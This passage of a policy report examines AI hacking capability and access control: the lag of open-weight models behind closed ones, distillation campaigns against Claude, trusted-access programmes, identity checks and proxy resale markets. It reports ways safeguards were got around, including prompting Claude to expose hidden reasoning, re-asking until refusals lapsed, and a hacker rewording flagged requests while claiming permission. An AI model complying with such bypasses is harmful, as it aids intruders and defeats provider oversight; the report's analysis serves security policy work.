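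| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, from Zhipu | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag is for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it had tested at the time. For models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. AISI treats the results from its cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It also didn't tune its setup to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

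Two other estimates fall in the same range. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* puts GLM-5, an earlier Zhipu model, 5.7 months behind. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the research group Epoch AI puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The agreement between different test collections is reassuring, although none of them has anyone defending the target.

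A lag of a few months matters when models improve this fast. If the length of task that a model can finish doubles every 4.7 months, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks about 55% as long, and one seven months behind can handle tasks about 36% as long. Such a lag is a substantial handicap for a complex intrusion but not for writing a phishing email, which models have been able to do for years.

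The lag also varies with the skill. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole range once in ten attempts. But on ExploitBench it didn't achieve full control with any of the 41 flaws. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar split. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, which no publicly evaluated model could solve at the end of 2025. On real targets it made progress but produced no confirmed success. So in the summer of 2026, restricting the best closed models held attackers back much more in writing exploits than in moving through a weak network.

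Open models had improved again by the end of the year. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and made it available for download in November. It performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5, from June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held". The comparison used three new ranges with basic protections such as real-time antivirus, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*.

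On one range, a small company network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos came close. These are too few attempts to show that either model is better, but they make a large gap between the two unlikely. Neither model solved Zero Energy, so the two Astra models still have a clear lead. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027.

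All these figures describe the past. A lag of six months means that the best open model today resembles a closed model from six months ago, but today's best closed model may not have an open equal six months from now. AISI warned in July that its estimate could not predict when open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But Moonshot took only a few months to match a Mythos model on the new ranges, which is one data point suggesting that the pattern will continue.

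### What it costs to switch

Attackers might still avoid a substitute that was expensive, hard to run or likely to refuse. Cost and refusals are small obstacles. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 for each successful attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again a few times. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given by the nonprofit SaferAI.

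Running the largest open models is harder. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights). Even at half a byte each, they need 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a desktop computer has. An attacker has to rent powerful servers or pay a company that hosts the model, and either provider could notice suspicious activity. This is a modest obstacle for a criminal group with stolen cloud accounts and hardly any obstacle for an intelligence agency.

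If a restriction leads an attacker to move from Claude, which keeps logs, to a private copy of Kimi, which doesn't, defenders lose whatever the provider might have seen. If the open model is just as useful for the job, they gain nothing in return.

### Removing attack material before release

Moonshot tried to make its own model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a worse substitute by removing cyberattack material from its training before releasing the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of the reduction frank and unusual for a product launch, but notes that the numbers were Moonshot's own and that nobody outside the company could check them before the weights came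 out.

Leaving attack material out of training is one of the few options open to a developer of open-weight models, but it had little effect. The model still gained 48 points over its predecessor, which suggests that most of its hacking ability came from general improvement at programming and long tasks. A developer can't remove those general skills without ruining the product. The version trained without attack material still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's December tests. Someone with the weights and suitable examples could probably also train some of the missing skill back in.

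The episode does show that a Chinese developer was willing to give up some performance to limit misuse. It is unclear how far the other developers would go.

### Copying a closed model

Open-weight models can catch up with closed ones partly through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. The student's developer sends the teacher very many questions or tasks, saves the answers, and trains the student to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about doing it secretly with a competitor's model, against the competitor's terms.

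A model's reasoning is the most valuable thing to copy. Leading models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and a student model can learn from this text how to reach the answer as well as the answer itself. Anthropic therefore keeps Claude's full reasoning hidden and returns only a reference to it. Anthropic reports that Alibaba got around this by instructing Claude in each request to write out its reasoning in its visible answer. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the references and got Claude to turn them back into text in a new session.

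In its September 2026 report, Anthropic attributes campaigns of this kind to seven Chinese AI developers since February. The developers reached Claude mainly through proxy networks of fraudulent accounts. The counts below cover very different periods, so they show the scale of each campaign but are a poor basis for ranking the companies.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
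| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Alibaba's campaign, the largest that Anthropic has measured, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the results to help train several versions of its Qwen models. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic told US senators about nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. Anthropic's later total covers an overlapping period and is about five times as high. Either the campaign grew sharply over the summer or Anthropic later traced more of the traffic to Alibaba.

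Zhipu's campaign relates most directly to hacking. Before releasing GLM-5.3, its researchers turned public collections of software flaws into capture-the-flag challenges, planning to train on a leading American model's solutions. They first tried Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up on it because its cyber safeguards spoiled the results. They then switched to the top model of another American company, which Anthropic doesn't name, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees chose these two models specifically because they judged the safeguards to be weaker.

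GLM-5.3 became the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. This is consistent with the campaign having worked but doesn't establish that it did, since GLM-5.2 already led the field before the campaign. The evidence is clearer on restricting a single model. Fable's safeguards worked, and Zhipu looked for the same lessons elsewhere in the American industry.

### Does hacking skill survive the copying?

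The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may not pass on an ability that is missing from the teacher model's answers. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for attack work, so a training set made of Claude's answers would contain very little of it. That would explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but badly on ExploitBench.

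Anthropic claims nearly the opposite. It says its own research shows that a distilled model can acquire dangerous cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about the subject, because better reasoning helps with almost everything. The distilled model does not inherit the original model's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting its Chinese competitors' copying as dangerous, so this claim needs independent support.

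Three months after Kimi K3's weak result on exploits, its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 81% on Moonshot's hacking test, with attack material removed from training. If general improvements can add that much, then blocking answers about attacks probably delays the copying of hacking skill but doesn't prevent it. The evidence is thin because Moonshot ran the test itself and neither model's training data is public.

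Withholding a model from the public is a stronger barrier than filtering its answers. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. But Moonshot matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new cyber ranges within about five months, so withholding it doesn't seem to have extended the usual lag.

Blocking most of the traffic is also not a reliable way to prevent distillation. Anthropic found that distillation gives large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If Anthropic had blocked nine-tenths of Alibaba's requests, about 15 million would still have gone through, more than it counted for DeepSeek.

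*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported on the June accusation for Global Times, a Chinese state-owned newspaper. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment by then. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that was among those Anthropic named in September. Tian said that the accusation came from "technological hegemony anxiety" and aimed to hold back China's progress. He also pointed out that distillation is common in the industry. Anthropic agrees, but it objects to the fraud and the lack of permission, so that point doesn't answer the charge.

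### Is a few months' delay worth having?

The cybersecurity writer Tom Uren thinks restriction has already failed. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to spend less effort on safeguards and export bans, and to prepare for a world where everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their own computer.

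Uren's main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who hacked at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS Research studied the files he left on a compromised server. His prompts were often vague, and the models supplied most of the technical knowledge. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request, stressed that he had permission, and carried on. Uren argues that by June 2026 the same man could have done as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that he could run himself.

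Uren is right about attackers who can manage with last year's model, because restricting the best closed model doesn't stop them. Many of the 832 banned accounts in Anthropic's sample probably belonged to such attackers, since most were used to seek help with writing or disguising malware. His argument is weaker for the most difficult attacks. Uren himself wrote that attackers couldn't simply ask an open-weight model to run a fully automated campaign. Five months later, no open-weight model that AISI had tested could solve Zero Energy, which two closed models solved every time.

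The reply to Uren is that open models will catch up, but the months before they do are valuable. AISI calls these months "preparation time". In that time, defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools without safeguards. How much this helps depends on how quickly defenders use the time.

Suppose a company releases a closed model on 1 January that can find a certain kind of flaw in widely used software, and successfully limits that use to vetted defenders. An open-weight model with the same ability appears six months later. Three organisations learn about one such flaw on 1 January and start work at once. The first needs one month to install a fix everywhere, the second six and the third twelve. These patching times are illustrative assumptions.

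| Patching time | Fixed by | Months exposed with no restriction | Months exposed with the restriction | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 February | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 months | 1 July | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 12 months | 1 January, a year later | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Controlling the model shortens an organisation's exposure by its patching time or the lag, whichever is shorter. The quick organisation gains only a month, because it would have been exposed for only a month. The one that needs six months gains the most in practice, since its exposure falls from six months to none. The slowest also gains six months, but it is still exposed for the second half of the year to anyone who can download a model. If the lag fell to four months, the middle organisation would be exposed for two months and the slowest for eight.

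So delay and better patching are worth more together than either side of the argument tends to recognise. Improving security across the economy, as Uren advises, makes the delay useful, and the delay gives slow organisations time to make those improvements.

The example's assumptions favor restriction in three ways. First, the six months could end before an open-weight model gives attackers the ability. This would happen if another company started selling an equally capable closed model with weak safeguards in March, or if somebody found a reliable way around the restriction in February. Second, once a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed, and they may not need the best model for that. Third, patching only deals with flaws in software. Many of the attackers described in Anthropic's and Amazon's reports got in with stolen or weak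 passwords, so their victims needed different preparations.

The result also depends on who counts as a vetted defender. Suppose the provider's government lets only its own citizens use the model, and a hospital abroad has to wait for the open-weight version. The hospital and the attackers then both get the ability on 1 July. If the hospital needs six months to find and fix its weaknesses, it is exposed for six months, the same as if everyone had got the model in January. Unless the hospital receives fixes made by others, the restriction delays its period of danger by six months but does not shorten it.

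## Deciding who may use the model

A provider that wants defenders to get a new hacking ability before attackers do must decide who the defenders are. The wording of a request rarely shows whether the sender is a defender, so providers make many of their decisions before any request arrives, starting with what the general public can buy.

### One model sold as two products

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale, while Mythos 5 went to members of Project Glasswing, which had been giving selected organisations an earlier model, Mythos Preview, since April. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 as risky cyber work, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Mythos 5 has fewer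 such checks.

Opus 4.8 is much weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview. CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* reports that it averaged about 5 out of 16 on a test of writing exploits, while Mythos Preview scored close to 10. Opus 4.8 also has safeguards, which cut the share of known flaws it could reproduce in a set of open-source projects from nearly 80% to about 1%.

The split lets the public use the model for programming and research before anyone has solved the cyber problem. A week before the release, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that, to the company's knowledge, no developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to release such a model widely. Fable 5's safeguards give up precision for strength. They block penetration testing (authorised break-ins that check a company's defences) and bug bounty work (finding flaws for a reward), and Anthropic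 expects to keep blocking both until it has "better controls to limit access to known good actors".

*How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), by the research and advisory firm Forrester, cites Anthropic's figure that under 5% of sessions switch to Opus. That average covers all users, most of whom never ask about hacking, so the switch could affect a large part of a professional security tester's work. Forrester also objects that Anthropic alone sets the limits, with no real public oversight, and that customers can't adjust them.

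Another weakness of selling one model in two versions is that anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards gains the abilities of Mythos. If the public model lacked those abilities, bypassing its safeguards would not provide them. Anthropic has kept the arrangement anyway. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again one model, and customers can get the Mythos version only through a verification programme.

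### What vetted users have to prove

A trusted access programme gives vetted users cyber help that the provider blocks for everyone else. The three big American providers each run one, with these requirements in late 2026:

| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak Trusted Access | Google's Fairwind Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations; individuals for the lowest tier | Organisations; individuals for the lower tier | Organisations, through a Google Cloud account team |
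| Main entry check | Photo ID and, for organisations, business registration | For individuals, an identity check and a hardware security key; a separate review for organisations | Background check on security history and ethical record |
| Extra proof for offensive work | Evidence of professional testing | Separate approval for the higher tier | None published |
| Use for customers | Separate approval for each service | Only through a partner programme | No sharing or resale of access |

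Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of access. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware, responding to intrusions and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Red Team Access adds authorised break-in tests and writing exploits, for up to 75 people in an organisation. Specialized Access is for up to 25 people who test systems such as power grids and transfers between banks, and Anthropic reviews applications for this tier with the US government. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier.

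For Red Team Access, an established testing firm needs one credential in its own name, which can be an accreditation, full membership of an international association of response teams, or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a flaw. These are sensible signs of skill, but skilled attackers could qualify too. GTG-10007, the group in Changsha that used Claude to hunt for unknown flaws, could presumably have earned a CVE credit by reporting one of them. Evidence of a firm's good intentions must therefore come mostly from the checks on who owns and runs it.

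OpenAI started its scheme in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The scheme now has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of how often models complete requests for advanced offensive work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

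Blue made so little difference because it removes only the filters around the model. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse such requests, and it still refuses them without the filters. OpenAI had to train a different version to change that. The test shows that approval for Blue gives almost no access to the most dangerous help. Blue may still be useful to defenders, because the test leaves out the malware analysis and code review for which OpenAI recommends it.

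OpenAI restricts its newest models further. It keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for Blue users, and only organisations with Red approval can get fewer refusals. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialised model, requires another approval in addition to Red.

Google took longer to explain its rules. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google published no selection criteria when it restricted a cyber model to governments and trusted partners in July. Google has since launched Fairwind, which its *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes as open to a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* mentions the background checks but barely explains what would make an applicant fail. Keeping this secret makes the checks harder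 to game, but an honest applicant whom Google rejects may not know what to fix.

### Excluded countries and excluded owners

A customer must first be in a country the provider serves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (for its Gemini API) publish lists of supported countries, none of which includes mainland China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from unsupported places more actively in July 2024. The trusted access programmes may cover fewer countries than these lists, and OpenAI warns that Daybreak isn't available in every region.

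These rules don't keep determined attackers out. GTG-1002 and GTG-10007 both used Claude although Anthropic doesn't sell to China, and there are several ways around a country list. The rules are more useful once a provider has identified a suspected attacker. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists creating an account from an unsupported location as grounds for a ban, so the company can close such an account without first proving that its owner hacked anyone.

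Access restrictions burden people who have done nothing wrong, including defenders. GTG-10007 did its hands-on intrusions against victims in China. A hospital there can't buy Claude to look for the weaknesses that attackers are using it to find, although it can download a Chinese model.

A company can also get around a country list by opening an office elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic therefore extended its ban to any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in an unsupported region. It argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or help the intelligence services wherever they operate, and that some had been getting access through foreign subsidiaries. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* at the time that the change would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI and Google base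 their country lists on where the customer is.

An ownership rule addresses a gap, because a parent company can order its subsidiary to hand over an account. But it is an imprecise way to screen for attackers, because it admits a shell company with a local owner on paper and rejects a large, well-known subsidiary that reports its ownership honestly.

Chinese services put more weight on knowing who the user is. China's rules on synthetic content, in force since January 2023, require providers to verify users' real identities, for example by mobile number or identity card number. Chinese phone companies register numbers to an identity document, so police can usually identify a person from a phone number. Foreign users have faced fewer checks. In 2025, for instance, they could sign up for DeepSeek's chat service with only an email address. Real-name registration therefore helps Chinese police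 trace Chinese users, but it may provide very little information about a foreigner who uses a Chinese model against a company in Europe.

### Checking a person's identity

American providers don't ask most users for identity documents when they sign up, but may do so later or for certain uses. Anthropic may ask when a user tries to reach particular capabilities, during routine account checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* noted that the company hadn't said which uses would trigger a request. This makes it harder for attackers to avoid triggering one, but it also means ordinary customers can't tell in advance when they will need to show identification.

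The user shows a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card to a camera and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept scans or digital identity cards. Persona, an outside company, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can look at the records when it needs to, such as for an appeal, and says it doesn't use them to train models. It will hand them over in response to a valid legal demand.

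If the document is genuine and the face matches, the provider knows who opened the account, but not what that person intends to do or whether someone else will use the account later. The check helps the provider enforce bans, because a banned person can't verify a second account with the same passport. It may also deter criminals who don't want their names in a provider's records.

Users have reason to dislike the check. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported worries about how the companies would store and use the data. Unlike a password, a passport image or face scan is hard to change once stolen. Some honest security researchers also work under pseudonyms because their findings embarrass governments or powerful companies. Anthropic does not report how many people abandon the process, so it is hard to say how many customers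 it loses to the check.

OpenAI asks more of individuals who want Daybreak Blue. Since October 2026 they have needed a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device the user must have in hand to log in. A passkey saved on a phone doesn't count. The key protects an approved account from thieves, which an identity check alone doesn't do. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. This matters because the process can fail. OpenAI has already had to remove some Blue users' access because of a technical fault in its verification and ask them to apply again.

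### Conditions after approval

The most important condition of approval is that the provider can monitor how the model is used. Anthropic requires everyone in its programme to accept data retention, except organisations that already have an exemption for its most capable models. It also requires human review of automated warnings by default. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support that review, so most Bedrock customers can't join.

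Requiring logs is more awkward for security teams than for most customers, because their conversations with the model may describe unfixed flaws in their own systems, which would be very useful to a thief. Forrester complained in June that Anthropic's 30-day rule overrode contracts that had promised no retention. Letting customers hold the logs themselves should help.

Providers also limit which systems customers may test. Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams (teams that imitate attackers to test defences) to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that the customer owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. Both rules rely mainly on the customer's word. Anthropic's published requirements don't mention a register of approved addresses against which it could check the server under attack.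 Such a register would catch some abuse, but it would also give the provider a list of its customers' sensitive systems, and it could omit the new machines that testers often discover during a test.

Most of the remaining conditions address stolen or shared access. Attackers already steal AI access, and an account with reduced safeguards is a much more attractive target than an ordinary one. For Defense Access, Anthropic therefore accepts only API keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will accept no API keys. OpenAI requires GPT-6 Cyber customers to connect from approved network addresses. Google DeepMind requires partners to track which employees use its cyber model and for what.

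A security firm that wants to use Claude for clients needs a separate approval from Anthropic. Usually, the firm's staff run the model and the client gets only a finished product, such as a report or a repaired program. This keeps the client from directing the model, though Anthropic still has to trust the firm to check who its clients are.

### Three applicants

Suppose an EU government's national response team helps ministries and hospitals when someone breaks into their networks. No country or ownership rule bars the team from using the model. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, and the tier covers most of what the team does. But Anthropic's default approval is for work on the applicant's own systems, and this team mostly works on other organizations' systems. A hospital it helps may count as a customer, in which case the team needs a further approval that takes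 about a week. In one of Anthropic's cases, attackers took over a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so the team has to apply long before it needs the model.

If the team also wants to test ministries' networks by attacking them, it can apply as a government red team. It would have to name its leader and show certificates, published work or a redacted report. Anthropic aims to answer in two weeks but says high demand is causing delays. Testing the national power grid could require Specialized Access, in which case the US government would take part in reviewing a European government's application to test its own infrastructure.

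Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and some national response teams sit inside intelligence agencies. Britain's NCSC is part of GCHQ, and Spain's CCN-CERT belongs to the country's intelligence service. Both do a lot of civilian defence, so it isn't clear that the caution would apply to them, but a rule meant to keep exploits from intelligence agencies could slow down teams that protect hospitals. OpenAI has a separate application route for governments, and Google names governments among its priority defenders, so the team would probably get some access from at least one of the three companies.

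**An independent bug hunter in Brazil** finds flaws in companies' websites and reports them for a reward. With a paid plan, a passport and a selfie, she can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, which includes Mythos models. Her options have improved a lot since June, when Fable 5 blocked bug bounty work and only organisations could get Mythos. She can now get help to confirm that a flaw is real, but not to develop a full exploit, because that requires Red Team Access, which is only for organisations.

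OpenAI would offer her Blue if it is available in her region and she buys a security key. Blue would reduce the refusals she gets from GPT-6 Sol, but not from GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best model. Google's programme accepts only organisations.

She could set up a company. Under Anthropic's rules, a small testing firm without a recognised credential needs a year-old business registration and at least two certified testers, which rules out a woman working alone. But a firm with a recent CVE credit in its own name meets the rule for established firms, which sets no minimum number of testers. She would still need an Enterprise or API account and controls such as background checks and company-managed devices, and even then approval isn't guaranteed. Excluding individuals is defensible, since a company has more to lose and is easier to sue, but it shuts out some of the people who are best at this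 work.

Suppose a Singapore company processes payments for shops, a Chinese parent owns 70% of it, and its security team is Singaporean. Singapore is on every provider's list of supported countries, but Anthropic's ownership rule excludes the company from all Anthropic models, including the public ones, regardless of who is on the team or what work it does. The team can't even use Claude to review its own code.

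If the Chinese parent owned 45%, that stake alone would not trigger the majority rule. The subsidiary might still fail the review for cyber access, in which Anthropic considers the applicant's legal environment, the chance that someone diverts the capability elsewhere, and the chance that a government compels access. Those are the right concerns here, and a case-by-case review can also consider safeguards such as local control of accounts. A flat ownership limit is easier to apply and harder to dispute, but it treats the payments company the same as a front for an intelligence service.

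OpenAI's and Google's country lists would let the subsidiary buy the ordinary models. OpenAI would weigh identity, risk and intended use before granting access to Daybreak, and Google would run its background check. Either company could refuse, and the subsidiary might never learn whether its owner was the reason. A refusal would also harm the shops that use the payment service, although none of them is Chinese-owned.

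### Do the tiers favour large American defenders?

There is a good deal of evidence that access programmes favour large and American organisations. The first 50 or so members of Glasswing included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. A US order had barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5, and when Anthropic got permission to restore the model in June, a set of American organisations got access first. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, starting with the United States. Forrester wrote in June that the divide between "haves and have-nots in cybersecurity just widened", because Mythos 5 required both approval and a large budget.

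The companies have addressed the concern about size fairly well. Mythos 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5.2 costs even less, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's subsidies are for water utilities, local governments, small banks and others with little money for security. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for work on open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain.

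Developers are also trying to reach small defenders without vetting each one. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting a user give the model instructions. A product can instead run Mythos in the background and show the user only a suggested fix or a security alert. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar plan to build its cyber models into security companies' products. This seems the most promising answer for a small hospital, which probably has nobody with the time or skill to question a model about exploits. It helps less when a response team faces an unfamiliar attack, because the team needs to ask questions that the product's designers didn't foresee.

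The part about nationality is harder to answer. Glasswing expanded abroad in June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were among those with access. OpenAI also planned to extend its subsidies to partner countries. But ten days after the Glasswing expansion, the US order cut the foreign members off from Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored some American members' access before theirs. Subsidies and cheaper tokens can't protect a foreign defender from losing access in this way.

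## How excluded users get in, and how it shows

Country lists and identity checks apply to the account holder, so an excluded user can get in by using another person's account, with or without that person's knowledge, or by opening one under a false name. Students who want cheap programming help use the same routes as spies and thieves, which makes the attackers harder to pick out.

### The resale market

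Chinese developers commonly reach Claude through "transfer stations", their name for proxy networks. Qian (2026) explains the arrangement in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*. A reseller runs a server abroad and controls a pool of Claude accounts. Customers connect their software to that server instead of Anthropic's and pay in yuan through an ordinary payment app. The server sends each request to Claude from one of the pooled accounts and returns the answer.

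Anthropic sees the reseller's network address and the details of the pooled account, but it usually can't tell who the customer is. If it asks for a passport, whoever lent or sold the account to the reseller shows theirs, and that person may never have used Claude. Banning the account removes it from the pool, but the customer's next request goes through another one.

The trade is hard to shut down because separate businesses handle its parts. Qian found that some sell accounts while others sell foreign phone numbers or payment cards, and almost nobody runs the whole chain. If a provider removes one reseller, the suppliers and customers are still there, and a replacement can open within hours. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed traffic meant for distillation with requests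 from unrelated customers.

Resold access can cost as little as a tenth of the official price. Resellers collect free trial credits, misuse student discounts and divide one flat-rate subscription among several customers, and some pay with stolen credit cards. One reseller, Poison Claude, told customers that it pooled accounts holding Amazon's free credits. Okta, which sells login security, reports in *Free tokens for sale* that a configuration mistake revealed that it had 881 users. Matt Lenhard found resellers also sending requests through companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots, according to a summary of his investigation in Willison (2026), *26th July 2026*.

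Free software makes it easier to start. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI products into a service other programs can call. Of these, 93% dated from 2026. About 19% of the routes to a model that the researchers traced supported choosing or rotating between accounts, which lets a user exceed any one account's free allowance. The study counts projects, so it doesn't show how many people use them or for what.

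Few of the customers appear to be attackers. Qian describes professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 resale services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Most of the papers were by authors in places where providers restrict access, such as China. The operators were much harder to identify than the customers, and 15 of the 17 services belonged to individuals who did not make their identity clear.

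Attackers can buy access from the same resellers. Anthropic reports that a Chinese studio running deceptive dating apps got access through resellers, as did developers serving virologists in countries where Claude isn't on sale. But in its cyber cases, Anthropic discusses stolen keys much more than purchased proxy access, so it is unclear how much hacking goes through the resale market.

Buyers also risk getting a different model from the one the reseller advertises. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, compared 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with the official services. Seven of the ten cheap resellers gave noticeably different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few resellers, chance could explain the gap. Different answers also don't prove that a reseller swapped the model,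 since it could have changed the instructions or settings. Zhang and colleagues used tests designed to identify models, and 11 of the 24 models they checked, from three resellers, failed.

An attacker who buys cheap access may therefore get a weaker model and less help. The reseller can also read and keep everything that passes through its server. Qian reports that some Chinese developers consider these logs the resellers' real source of profit, although she could not verify how often resellers sell them. If resellers keep the logs, the reseller an attacker used may have the best record of a disguised attack, but investigators would have to find that reseller first.

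### Chinese services that passed requests to Claude

People who buy from a transfer station intend to use Claude. But according to Anthropic, requests also ended up at transfer stations from Moonshot and DeepSeek customers who had asked for a Chinese model.

Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It saved at least some of the exchanges for distillation. If it spread the requests evenly, each account sent between five and six a day. Many honest customers use Claude far more than that, so a limit on each account's use would not have caught the operation.

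Anthropic judged that one of these customers likely had ties to the Chinese military. This user loaded surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities, and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. Another customer, an engineer building a system for a large state-owned company, exposed internal code and working login details from several Chinese companies.

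DeepSeek was more selective, forwarding some of the requests from users who reached it through certain coding tools. One of these users was an IT worker handling data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry, and his requests included working login details for a government database.

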